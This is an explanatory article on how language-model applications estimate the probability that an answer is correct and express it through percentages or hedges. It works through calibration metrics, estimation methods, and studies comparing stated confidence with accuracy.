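# Stating confidence and adjusting answers: how language-model applications can use an estimate that an answer is right

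## What is a predicted confidence, and what can an application do with it?

A predicted confidence is an estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that a language model's answer is correct. The estimate is useful because a model's wrong answers often read as fluently as its right ones. Applications built on language models, such as chatbots and search tools, can use it to treat doubtful answers differently from reliable ones.

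Suppose a user asks which US state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. The model answers "Wyoming" (the correct answer is Idaho), and the application estimates that this answer has a 20% chance of being right. The application could, for example, tell the user, "Possibly Wyoming, but I'm only about 20% sure." A confidence that the model writes out for the reader, as a number, a label or a phrase, is a stated confidence. Research papers often call it verbalised confidence.

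The application can also change what the user receives. It could say that it doesn't know, give a less specific answer such as "a state in the western US", search the web and answer again, or pass the question to a stronger model. An answer adjustment is any such change made because predicted confidence is low. The user may never learn that it happened. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) lists similar responses and adds referral to a human expert.

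### When is the estimate any good?

A single answer is either right or wrong, so an estimate of 20% only makes sense as a claim about many answers. Estimates are calibrated if about 20% of the answers given a 20% estimate are right, and the same holds at every other value. In symbols, P(correct | confidence = q) = q for every q.

The usual measure of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the answers into groups with similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

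ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy of group − average confidence of group|

Suppose a model gives ten answers with a stated confidence of 90%, and six are right. It gives another ten with a stated confidence of 60%, and five are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.30 and 0.10. Each group holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.20.

Discrimination is a different property. It is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is commonly measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The twenty answers include eleven right and nine wrong, which makes 99 pairs. In 30 pairs, the right answer has 90% confidence and the wrong one 60%. In 49 pairs the two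 are tied, and in the remaining 20 the wrong answer has higher confidence. The AUROC is therefore (30 + 24.5) ÷ 99, or about 0.55, which is only slightly better than chance.

Now suppose the model states 55% for all twenty answers. Eleven of the twenty are correct, which is 55%, so its ECE is zero and it is perfectly calibrated. But its AUROC is 0.5, because the user learns that nearly half the answers are wrong but not which ones.

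A model can also rank its answers perfectly but be poorly calibrated. If it states 99% for every right answer and 98% for every wrong one, its AUROC is 1, but its ECE is about 0.44 when all twenty answers are in one group. A person reading these confidences would trust every answer, while a program that withholds any answer below 98.5% would give only right ones.

Poor calibration is the easier of the two defects to repair. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes several standard methods that use answers already known to be right or wrong to map a model's raw confidence onto better-calibrated values. In the twenty-answer example, replacing 90% with 60% and 60% with 50% brings the ECE to zero. The AUROC stays at 0.55 because the order of the answers hasn't changed.

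Whether calibration or discrimination matters more depends on whether the application states its confidence or adjusts its answers. If it shows users "60%", it needs calibration, so that about 60% of the answers with that number are right. If it uses confidence to decide which answers to recheck, it mostly needs discrimination, so that wrong answers tend to get lower confidence than right ones. In the example, rechecking every answer below 75% would find five errors in ten answers, only slightly more than the average of 4.5 in ten answers chosen at random.

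The Brier score combines both properties. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. The overconfident model, which states 90% and 60%, scores 0.295, worse than the uninformative model, which always states 55% and scores 0.248.

Real models show the same difference between calibration and ranking. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked a DeepSeek model 99 trivia questions and then, in a separate request, asked how likely each of its answers was to be true. Its estimates averaged 0.776 although 90.9% of the answers were right, for an ECE of 0.133. The estimates were too low overall but still separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an AUROC of 0.920. That AUROC is rough because only nine answers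 were wrong. *Revisiting uncertainty estimation and calibration of large language models* (2025) compared 80 models and also found that good calibration does not guarantee a good ranking of errors.

### How a model writes, and what its probabilities mean

Models produce text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step, the model computes a probability for each token that could come next. The software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Dong (2025), a Google tutorial titled *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, gives the example "The best thing about living in Toronto is the", after which Google's Gemini model gives higher probabilities to words such as "diversity" and "food". The software often picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same question can get different answers.

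These numbers are probabilities that the model will write a given token, not that its answer is correct. If "Wyoming" gets 0.4, the model has a 40% chance of writing "Wyoming" at that point. Yang and colleagues point out that token probabilities reflect how plausible a text is given the training data, which overlaps with truth but isn't the same thing. The methods below try in different ways to get from plausibility to an estimate of correctness.

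### Ways of estimating confidence

Much of the current work starts from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study by the AI company Anthropic of models with up to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The researchers began with multiple-choice questions and read off the probability the model gave to each answer letter. The largest models were well calibrated, as long as they saw the lettered options before choosing. Replacing one option with "none of the above" hurt both accuracy and calibration.

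Token probabilities are easy to read when the answer is a single token from a fixed list. In Dong's example, a model labels a lukewarm remark about a restaurant as positive, negative or neutral, and gives "Neutral" a log probability (the natural logarithm of the probability) of −0.0214, or a probability of about 98%. Free text is harder because the model divides its probability between different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens also penalises long answers, so researchers often average the logarithms instead.

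For long reasoning, token probabilities may not even separate right answers from wrong ones. *Pinocchio* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on a set of hard reasoning problems. The average log probability had an AUROC of 0.413, worse than the 0.5 expected by chance, and the sum reached only 0.521. One plausible reason is that most tokens in a worked solution are routine wording, so their probabilities are weak evidence of whether the crucial step was right.

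For free text, Kadavath and colleagues instead had the model answer a question, then prompted it to evaluate its answer. The second prompt contains the question, the proposed answer, and two options, (A) True and (B) False. The probability the model assigns to (A) is P(True), the estimate that the answer is correct. With no worked examples in the prompt, P(True) clustered near 50% and was poorly calibrated. It improved when the prompt included examples, and improved further on short-answer tasks when the prompt also included five of the model's own attempts at the question before the one to be evaluated was presented. Answers with P(True) above 0.5 were right much more often than answers overall.

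P(True) sometimes improves only slightly on token probabilities. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares it with average token probability on science exam questions. With the study's default prompt, switching to P(True) lowered the ECE of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, from 0.134 to 0.064. For an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, ECE fell only from 0.383 to 0.339, which is still a very large error.

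An application can estimate confidence without the model's probabilities by asking the same question several times and counting how often each answer appears. If four of ten answers to the rodeo question are "Wyoming", the estimate for "Wyoming" is 40%. Differently worded answers can mean the same thing, so many versions of this method use a second model to judge whether one answer implies another. Wang and Zhang describe more than a dozen variants.

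Agreement between repeated answers can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. When Meyer and colleagues collected three further answers to each trivia question, all three repeated the original mistake in four of the DeepSeek model's nine errors and in two of the eight made by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Agreement also means little where many answers are acceptable, because a model can tell a different joke on each request without being unsure of anything.

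Another method uses the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes to produce the next token. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) fed models fifty questions with right and wrong answers attached and recorded the activations about two-thirds of the way through each model's layers. The average difference between the right-answer and wrong-answer activations gives a direction, and a new answer's score is how far its activations lie along that direction. The score can rank answers, but turning it into a probability takes a further calibration step. A direction learned from science questions also worked on other school subjects, but not on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions.

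Kadavath and colleagues had found the same problem with transfer. They added an extra output to their model and trained it to predict P(IK), short for "I know", which is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it produces an answer. To make the training data, they sampled thirty answers to each trivia question and marked them right or wrong. The AUROC was 0.864 on new trivia questions but 0.606 on a task of guessing the missing last word of a passage. It rose to 0.853 on that task once they included it in the training.

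In their paper, the 52-billion-parameter model gave the rodeo question a P(IK) of 18%, which rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article on the Idaho hall of fame. The estimate changed with the information in the prompt, which is useful for an application that searches before it answers.

P(IK) may measure how hard a question is for any model, rather than what this particular model knows. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of equal size with different training data. On questions that only the first could answer, its average P(IK) was 0.463 and the second model's was 0.409. On questions that only the second could answer, the averages were 0.408 and 0.477. The estimate therefore reflects some self-knowledge, but the model that could answer averaged only about six percentage points higher than the one that couldn't.

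The simplest method is to ask the model for a number. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) gives a typical prompt, which repeats the question and the model's full answer, asks "How confident are you that the proposed answer is correct?", and requires a number from 0 to 100. The researchers then divide that number by 100. Other versions ask for the number along with the answer, or for several candidate answers with a probability for each. Wang and Zhang warn that the number may reflect a learned style of communication. The number also depends on how the request is phrased. When Meyer and colleagues reworded the request but kept the answers fixed, the stated confidence crossed an 80% threshold for between 4% and 9% of answers.

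Wang and Zhang tested 24 text-only methods on four models and four sets of questions. None was consistently best, but methods that compare several candidate answers or combine several signals generally did well.

### When the estimates disagree

Two of these methods can give different results for the same answer. For example, a model may write "definitely Wyoming" when only four of its ten attempts give that answer. Faithfulness is the agreement between the confidence a model expresses and its confidence measured by other means, such as repeated answers. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports a wide gap between the two in models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. When asked for a percentage, these models gave a near-maximum figure more than 90% of the time. The stated percentages had AUROCs close to chance, while simple classifiers reading the models' activations on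 the same questions reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Faithfulness does not guarantee accuracy. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times out of ten, with a stated confidence of 100%, that confidence matches the model's consistency exactly, but the user is still misinformed.

### What each method costs and what access it needs

| Method | What the application needs | Extra work for each answer |
|---|---|---|
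| Token probabilities | The probability of each token | Almost none |
| P(True) | The probability of one token, or several True/False replies | One short request, or several |
| Agreement among repeated answers | Text only | Several more full answers |
| Classifier on activations | The model's internals, plus labelled examples | One pass through the model at most |
| Asking for a number | Text only | A few more tokens, or one short request |

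Estimating confidence from repeated answers takes the most computation. Yang and colleagues estimate that some methods need 2 to 20 times as much as a normal answer, or more, and doubt that providers would accept this. Reading activations takes much less. Armstrong and colleagues needed about 250 passes through the model to find their direction, which took under five minutes on a consumer graphics card, and one pass per answer after that. *Pinocchio* falls between the two. It uses a separate 8-billion-parameter model, which must first be trained to predict correctness from the text alone. This model takes about 0.1 seconds per answer, and its AUROC was 0.811 on the hard problems where token probabilities failed.

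Access is often the tighter limit. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) divides the methods into black-box ones, which use only the text a model returns, and white-box ones, which need token probabilities, activations or the model's parameters. Anyone who runs an open model can use either kind. Customers of the big commercial models mostly can't read activations, and token probabilities are becoming harder to get. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, requires applications to drop requests for token probabilities whenever the model reasons before answering, and GPT-6 Astra always reasons first. Developers can run software written for OpenAI's models on Anthropic's models, but Anthropic ignores the software's requests for token probabilities, according to *OpenAI SDK compatibility*.

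Google made log probabilities available for Gemini in 2025. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a developer posting as J_Kvt found that Gemini 2.5 Flash returned them but the newer 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not.

An application without token probabilities can still estimate P(True), though more crudely. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) does this by asking for the True/False verdict several times and taking the share of "True" replies. Otherwise, the application can generate several answers, train a separate predictor, or ask the model for a confidence number and test how reliable it is.

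## How is a confidence put into words, and do the words carry it?

An application with a predicted confidence has to decide how to convey it to the user. Suppose the model now answers the rodeo question with "Idaho", and the application estimates a 60% chance that this is right. The application could present the answer in at least six ways.

| Format | The answer at 60% | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
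| Percentage | "Idaho (60% confident)" | Exact, and easy for a program to use | Can look more precise than the estimate is |
| High/low label | "Idaho. Confidence: low" | Quick to read | Very different estimates share a label |
| Probability phrase | "It's likely Idaho" | Sounds natural and doesn't feign precision | Readers attach different numbers to it |
| First-person hedge | "I think it's Idaho, but I'm not sure" | Clear that the doubt is about the model's own answer | Vague, and sounds like a person |
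| Impersonal hedge | "It appears to be Idaho" | Suits formal writing | Unclear whether the model is unsure or the facts are in dispute |
| Marks on single claims | "It's in Idaho [60%], a western state [99%]" | Shows which part is doubtful | Needs an estimate for every claim |

A label depends on a cut-off that the reader may not know. The Idaho answer gets "high" if that label starts at 50%, but "low" if it starts at 75%. A percentage avoids this problem if the reader takes "confidence" to mean the chance of being right, but not everyone does.

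A hedge is a phrase that weakens a claim. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) lists dozens, and some of the impersonal ones, such as "It has been suggested that", imply an outside source that may not exist. First-person hedges can sound human, and Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) warn in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* that human-like expressions of doubt could blur the distinction between software and a human speaker.

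A model's stated percentage is often less precise than it looks. Terranova and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and found that they favoured multiples of five. On multiple-choice questions, these percentages were worse calibrated than the same models' verbal hedges, which the researchers converted into numbers using human ratings. The hedges were also poorly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.49 in a smaller test on open-ended questions.

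### Who chooses the words?

An application can produce a hedged answer in two ways. It can use a separate predictor to estimate whether the answer is correct and then set the wording to match, or it can let the model write its own hedge.

In *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration* (2022), Mielke, Szlam and colleagues built an early system with a separate predictor. Their chatbot's tone was a poor guide to whether its trivia answers were right. They trained a small classifier to predict correctness from the chatbot's activations, and trained the chatbot to sound confident, sound unsure or admit ignorance depending on a control signal. They then used the classifier's estimate to set the signal, and the chatbot's tone became a much better guide to its accuracy.

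Putting an estimate into words requires a dictionary that maps numbers to phrases. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) builds one automatically. One model lists hedges, from "my random guess is" to "definitely", and a second writes 20 sentences with each hedge. The method then collects confidence scores and fits a probability distribution for each hedge, so that a phrase stands for a range of values instead of a single number. The sentences make claims that nobody can check, presumably so that the scores reflect the phrase and not the rater's knowledge of the facts.

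With a separate predictor, a developer can test the confidence estimate and its wording independently. If "likely" misleads users, the developer can find out whether the estimate was wrong or the word was poorly chosen. However, the application then needs an extra component.

A model can hedge in its own words without any extra software, but the application then gets no numerical confidence. Wang and Zhang describe three ways to turn the hedge into a number: look the phrase up in a table of human ratings, learn a value for each phrase from a small set of examples, or ask another model to judge the phrase in context.

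By default, how models express uncertainty may also depend on things unrelated to how likely the answer is to be right. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) summarises earlier studies of this. One found that models hedged little because they favoured helpfulness and decisiveness. Another found that models were less likely to explain a probability when the situation was more severe or the user sounded anxious.

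### What number does a phrase stand for?

Some researchers fix the meanings in advance. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, showed models a multiple-choice question together with the answer they had already given, and told them to choose one of ten phrases:

| Phrase | Probability that the answer is correct |
|---|---|
| No chance | 0–10% |
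| Really unlikely | 10–20% |
| Chances are slight | 20–30% |
| Unlikely | 30–40% |
| Less than even | 40–50% |
| Better than even | 50–60% |
| Likely | 60–70% |
| Very good chance | 70–80% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 90–100% |

The confidence in the Idaho answer falls on the boundary between two ranges, so it could be put as "better than even" or "likely". A larger problem is that a user who reads only "likely" doesn't see the ranges the model was given.

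Other scales define "likely" differently. In the prompt used in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), "likely" means 66–84%, and 60% is only "somewhat likely". *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares three official scales, on which "likely" means 66–90% (European Food Safety Authority), 66–100% (the UN's climate panel, the IPCC) and 60–90% (NATO). An 80% chance is "likely" on all four scales, but not on the one Kumaran and colleagues used.

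Ten steps may also be too many for human readers. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, an essay from the 1960s, Kent describes how he and a colleague tried to standardise the language of US intelligence reports. They began with eleven phrases and attached odds to each, but soon decided that the distinctions were finer than their evidence could support and that readers would miss them anyway. Their second version had five levels between certainty and impossibility. In it, "probable", or its accepted synonym "likely", meant 75%, give or take about 12 points.

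Some of Kent's colleagues resisted even this, because they thought fixed definitions gave ordinary language a false precision. They also pointed out that many readers want only a general impression and will miss an exact meaning however carefully the writer chooses the word. Kent regretfully conceded the second point.

### People read the same phrase differently

Kent's interest in the problem began with a report from March 1951, which called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". A State Department official asked what odds the analysts had in mind. Kent had meant about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

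Some words convey confidence more reliably than others. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports a survey that found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions. Readers disagree partly because they have their own definitions. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, one person may always take "likely" to mean at least 50% and another at least 75%. Some studies cast doubt on whether individuals are even this consistent, since context can change how the same person reads a phrase.

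Publishing a table of definitions helps little if readers don't look at it. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment by Budescu and colleagues with sentences from IPCC reports. Participants who had only a link to the definitions opened it about one time in eight, and their interpretations were consistent with the official meaning 27% of the time. When the numbers were in brackets beside each phrase, interpretations were consistent 40% of the time.

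Wintle and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 924 people and sentences from US intelligence reports. Participants gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability they thought each author meant. Their average agreement with the official ranges was 32% without definitions and 66% when the ranges appeared in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". A link to the table of ranges, or a box that appeared when the reader pointed at the phrase, made no clear difference.

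The order of word and number matters too. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes a study that compared "unlikely [20% chance]" with "20% chance [unlikely]". When the word came first, people leaned towards outcomes at the end of the possible range or beyond it. When the number came first, their responses fell fairly evenly on both sides of the correct one. The study tested only one low probability, but it gives applications some reason to put the number first, as in "60% chance (likely)".

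These studies concern human forecasts, but Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers of seven languages about hedged answers from an AI, with 80 answers per language. For each answer, participants gave the lowest and highest confidence the AI seemed to have. The range averaged 23 percentage points in English and 29 in Hindi. Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher values than others to the least certain answers, while Japanese speakers gave lower values to highly certain ones.

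Those differences may come partly from the wording, because a model wrote the hedges in each language and the Japanese phrases may have been weaker than the English ones. The researchers also excluded participants whose ranges differed too much from the intended level of certainty, which removes careless answers but perhaps also some genuine disagreement.

### Models know the words better than they use them

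A model could mislead readers because it has learned the wrong meanings for words that express confidence. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, tested this by asking 19 models to give a number from 0 to 100 for each of eleven words and phrases. They compared the results with average human values from 20 older studies. Taken together, the models put the phrases in the same order as people did and came close to the human values for most. The largest gap was for "possible", which models put at about 51 and people at about 37. People have never agreed on that word, and Kent wanted analysts to reserve it for when they couldn't estimate the odds.

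The models' values were somewhat too high overall compared with people's. Their averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to about 96, while the human averages add up to 85. So if a model uses "unlikely" to mean the probability it assigns to that word, readers will tend to infer a lower one, which would be falsely reassuring in a medical answer about side effects.

Petridis and colleagues also checked whether each model converted between numbers and phrases consistently. They gave the model a number, asked for a matching phrase, and then asked in a new request what number the phrase stood for. GPT-5.5 missed the original number by 4.5 points on average, and the older GPT-4o by 7. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, missed by almost 28 points, which is worse than the average miss of 25 from answering 50 every time.

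Even a good dictionary for turning confidence phrases into numbers can be wrong in some contexts. Petridis and colleagues cite Belém and colleagues, who found that models give the same phrase a higher number when it accompanies a statement they treat as true. People do this too, but much less.

The stronger models interpret probability words fairly accurately, but this doesn't show that they choose the right words for their own answers. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected human values for 115 phrases from earlier psychology research. They then prompted models to hedge while answering questions, graded the answers, and calculated which value for each phrase best predicted correctness.

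For GPT-4o on a set of science questions, some of the results were far from the human values:

| Phrase | Human value | Value fitted to GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|
| almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| likely | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| I think | 0.63 | 0.71 |

On these figures, "I think" was a better sign of a right answer than "very likely". This is consistent with GPT-4o's good result in the word-and-number test, because a model can translate "very likely" correctly when asked and still attach it to answers that are often wrong. The exact values deserve some caution. Taken literally, a zero for "likely" would mean that answers with that hedge were never right, but it more plausibly comes from sparse data or the fitting method.

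The hedges were still useful once the researchers fitted a numerical value to each one. On a set of school maths problems, scoring GPT-4o's hedges by the values people assign to them gave an AUROC of 0.41, worse than chance. Using the fitted values raised it to about 0.6. An application can use the fitted values internally, but a user reading the answer has only the ordinary meanings of the words.

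### Do hedges follow the model's measured confidence?

A hedge could also fail to predict correctness because the model's underlying confidence is itself wrong. Tests of faithfulness separate the two problems. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024), by Yona, Aharoni and Geva, set the pattern for this work. It compares two numbers for each claim. Decisiveness, D, is how certain the wording would sound to a reader. Confidence, C, is how far the model's repeated answers agree with the claim. The faithfulness of the claim is

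F = 1 − |D − C|

If C is 0.6, a flat "It's Idaho" (D = 1) scores 0.6. "It's likely Idaho", if readers take that as 0.65, scores 0.95.

The overall score gives every level of confidence equal weight, so a model that never hedges gets 0.5. Yona and colleagues found that the models of the time mostly answered decisively, even when their repeated answers to a question disagreed. When asked to express uncertainty, the models hedged more, but their hedges matched the measured confidence poorly.

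Newer models reason at length before they answer, and their working often contains hesitation and self-correction. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether such language reflects real doubt. They studied seven open models on five sets of maths, science, law and reasoning questions. Another model rated the decisiveness of each step in the working, and its ratings agreed well with human ones on short texts (a correlation of 0.88). The researchers measured confidence in three ways:

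- from the token probabilities in each step;
- from token probabilities combined with the model's activations, carrying doubt forward from earlier steps;
- by restarting the working ten times from the same point and counting how many continuations were consistent with the original step.

DeepSeek-R1-8B and QwQ-32B, two of the reasoning models, had average faithfulness scores between 0.66 and 0.78, depending on the measure. These scores aren't directly comparable with 0.5, because Gani and colleagues averaged only over the range of confidence that each model showed. If that range is narrow, a model can score well by using the same tone throughout.

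Correlations are more informative because they measure whether the wording becomes firmer as confidence rises. Across whole chains of reasoning, the correlation was 0.63 when confidence was estimated from token probabilities but only 0.10 when it was estimated from repeated continuations. Whether we judge a model's words to be faithful therefore depends heavily on which estimate we treat as its real confidence.

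The clearest result came from pairs of models with the same design, one of which had extra training on long worked solutions. On graduate-level questions, this training made Llama-3.1-8B sound more hesitant without making it less confident. Its decisiveness fell from 0.80 to 0.46, while its confidence, measured with the help of activations, rose slightly from 0.84 to 0.89. Faithfulness fell from 0.82 to 0.53. Prompts that had made other models' hedges more faithful had almost no effect on reasoning models.

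Wording can also faithfully reflect a model's confidence when that confidence is far too high. On a set of very hard expert questions, DeepSeek-R1-8B's answers had an average decisiveness of 0.68, close to its average measured confidences of 0.65 to 0.73, but only 6% of the answers were right.

All these scores rely on the assumption that a hedge means what a human reader would take it to mean. A model might instead use "perhaps" consistently but with its own meaning, which an application could learn and translate. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for such consistent meanings in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. For each phrase, they averaged the model's confidence in the sentences containing it, measuring confidence by agreement among repeated answers. They treated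 the absence of a hedge as a phrase too.

Liu and Cohan's seven measures cover how well a phrase's average predicts confidence on new questions, how much the averages vary, whether phrases keep their order, and how the averages relate to accuracy and to faithfulness as humans would judge it. Within one set of questions, the averages were fairly dependable, missing the confidence of new sentences by 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. When Liu and Cohan applied the averages to a different set of questions, the error grew to between 0.12 and 0.29.

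This is a serious problem because different phrases went with similar levels of confidence. In 12 of the 13 models, confidence varied more between question sets for the same phrase than between phrases within the same set. A model could therefore be more confident when it said "perhaps" on easy questions than when it said "probably" on hard ones. Larger models used each phrase more consistently, but their confidence also differed less from one phrase to another.

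For most of the models reported, the order of the phrases was stable across sets of questions only when the "no hedge" category was included. Without it, the average correlation between rankings on different sets of questions fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. One small model kept its ranking, but most mainly distinguished between hedging and not hedging. To interpret these models' hedges, an application would need to define what each phrase means for each kind of question, or it could treat every hedge as the same mild warning.

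## How well does stated confidence match correctness?

A stated percentage is easier to test than a hedge, which first has to be converted to a number. Early tests of stated percentages gave mixed results. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) cites two of them. Tian and colleagues (2023) found that chat models trained on human preferences stated confidences that were better calibrated than the models' answer probabilities, while Xiong and colleagues found that agreement among repeated answers worked better than stated confidence. According to *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), Xiong's team also found that stated confidence was often too high, though calibration tended to improve in more capable models.

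### Confidence stays near 90% while accuracy varies

*Revisiting uncertainty estimation and calibration of large language models* tested its 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions with up to ten options. The researchers used a single prompt to have each model reason briefly, answer, hedge if unsure, and state a confidence from 0 to 100. They then compared three estimates of confidence in the same answer, which were the stated number, the average token probability, and how firm the wording was, as rated by another model. The table gives some of the results. DeepSeek's models didn't return valid token probabilities.

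| Model | Accuracy | ECE: number | ECE: tokens | ECE: wording | AUROC: number | AUROC: tokens | AUROC: wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 0.84 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
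| DeepSeek chat | 0.78 | 0.11 | – | 0.17 | 0.76 | – | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek reasoner | 0.85 | 0.06 | – | 0.09 | 0.78 | – | 0.74 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.75 |

Averaged over all 80 models, wording did best, by roughly 10% on both measures. There were many exceptions. GPT-4.1's token probabilities, for example, were much better calibrated than its words or numbers. Very small models also make wording look somewhat better than it is, because they often ignored the requested format. The judge rated those answers as unsure, and most of them were wrong.

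Most of the large drop in ECE with reasoning in this table comes from more accurate answers. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its accuracy plus its ECE equals its average stated confidence. Otherwise, the sum is somewhat higher than that average. For Qwen3-8B, the sum is about 91% both with and without reasoning. For Qwen3-32B, it is 93% without reasoning and 94% with it, and for both DeepSeek models it is about 90%. Even for Qwen3-0.6B, which answered a quarter of the questions correctly, it is 91%. These models seem to state confidence near 90% regardless of their accuracy, so their ECE falls as their accuracy rises.

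A change in accuracy alone doesn't raise AUROC in this way, and reasoning improved AUROC less, by 0.02 to 0.05 for the stated numbers in the table. High accuracy doesn't guarantee good discrimination. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning got 91.5% of its scored answers right, but its stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.58.

For the larger models, asking the same question again and measuring how well the answers agreed did better than any of the three methods that need less compute. For Qwen3-32B without reasoning, agreement based on ten further answers to each question had an ECE of 0.08 and an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.23 and 0.69 for the model's stated confidence.

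### Does reasoning help when accuracy stays the same?

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares six reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with non-reasoning counterparts on trivia questions and harder exam questions. The trivia questions help separate reasoning's effect on confidence from its effect on accuracy, because long reasoning adds little accuracy when a model either knows a fact or doesn't. In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning model was better on all three measures used, ECE, Brier score and AUROC.

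In one pair of models built on Qwen2.5-32B, the reasoning model was only one point more accurate on trivia than the non-reasoning model (73% against 72%), but its ECE was much lower (0.042 against 0.129). Their AUROCs were similar (0.782 against 0.769). The non-reasoning model put more than 80% of its answers in the 85% or 95% confidence groups, while the reasoning model used a wider range of confidence levels. In another pair, from the GLM family, the reasoning model was less accurate on a second set of factual questions (57% against 64%) but had better calibration and a higher AUROC.

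The researchers also stopped the reasoning at different points and asked for an answer and a confidence level. Reasoning models became steadily better calibrated as their reasoning continued, while non-reasoning models showed no reliable trend and sometimes got worse. The non-reasoning models' calibration did improve when they were shown worked examples of slow, self-correcting reasoning. So the benefit seems to come from considering alternatives and checking, not only from the extra training.

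One of the six comparisons is doubtful because the published tables give identical figures for two different models, QwQ and Qwen3 in its thinking mode. At least one set is probably a copying error. The benefit applies to the final number but may not extend to the tone of the working, which Gani and colleagues found could become less faithful after training on long solutions.

### The strongest models are still overconfident on hard tasks

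ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 commercial models on 200 unpublished questions with four options each. The questions cover spatial reasoning, exact calculation, the recall of particular words from well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a certain Madrid kiosk on a given day. Each model went through the set three times.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
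|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.760 | 0.069 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.827 | 0.086 | 0.103 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 0.749 | 0.078 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 0.766 | 0.067 | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 0.758 | 0.076 | 0.121 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.553 | 0.344 | 0.367 |
| One human volunteer | 0.705 | 0.053 | 0.105 |

Random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% would give a Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. The best did about as well as the volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. More reasoning effort did not clearly improve GPT-5's ECE, since the differences are within the variation between runs. On the unknowable questions, the better models usually stated 25%, as they should if they were guessing, but were right more often than that.

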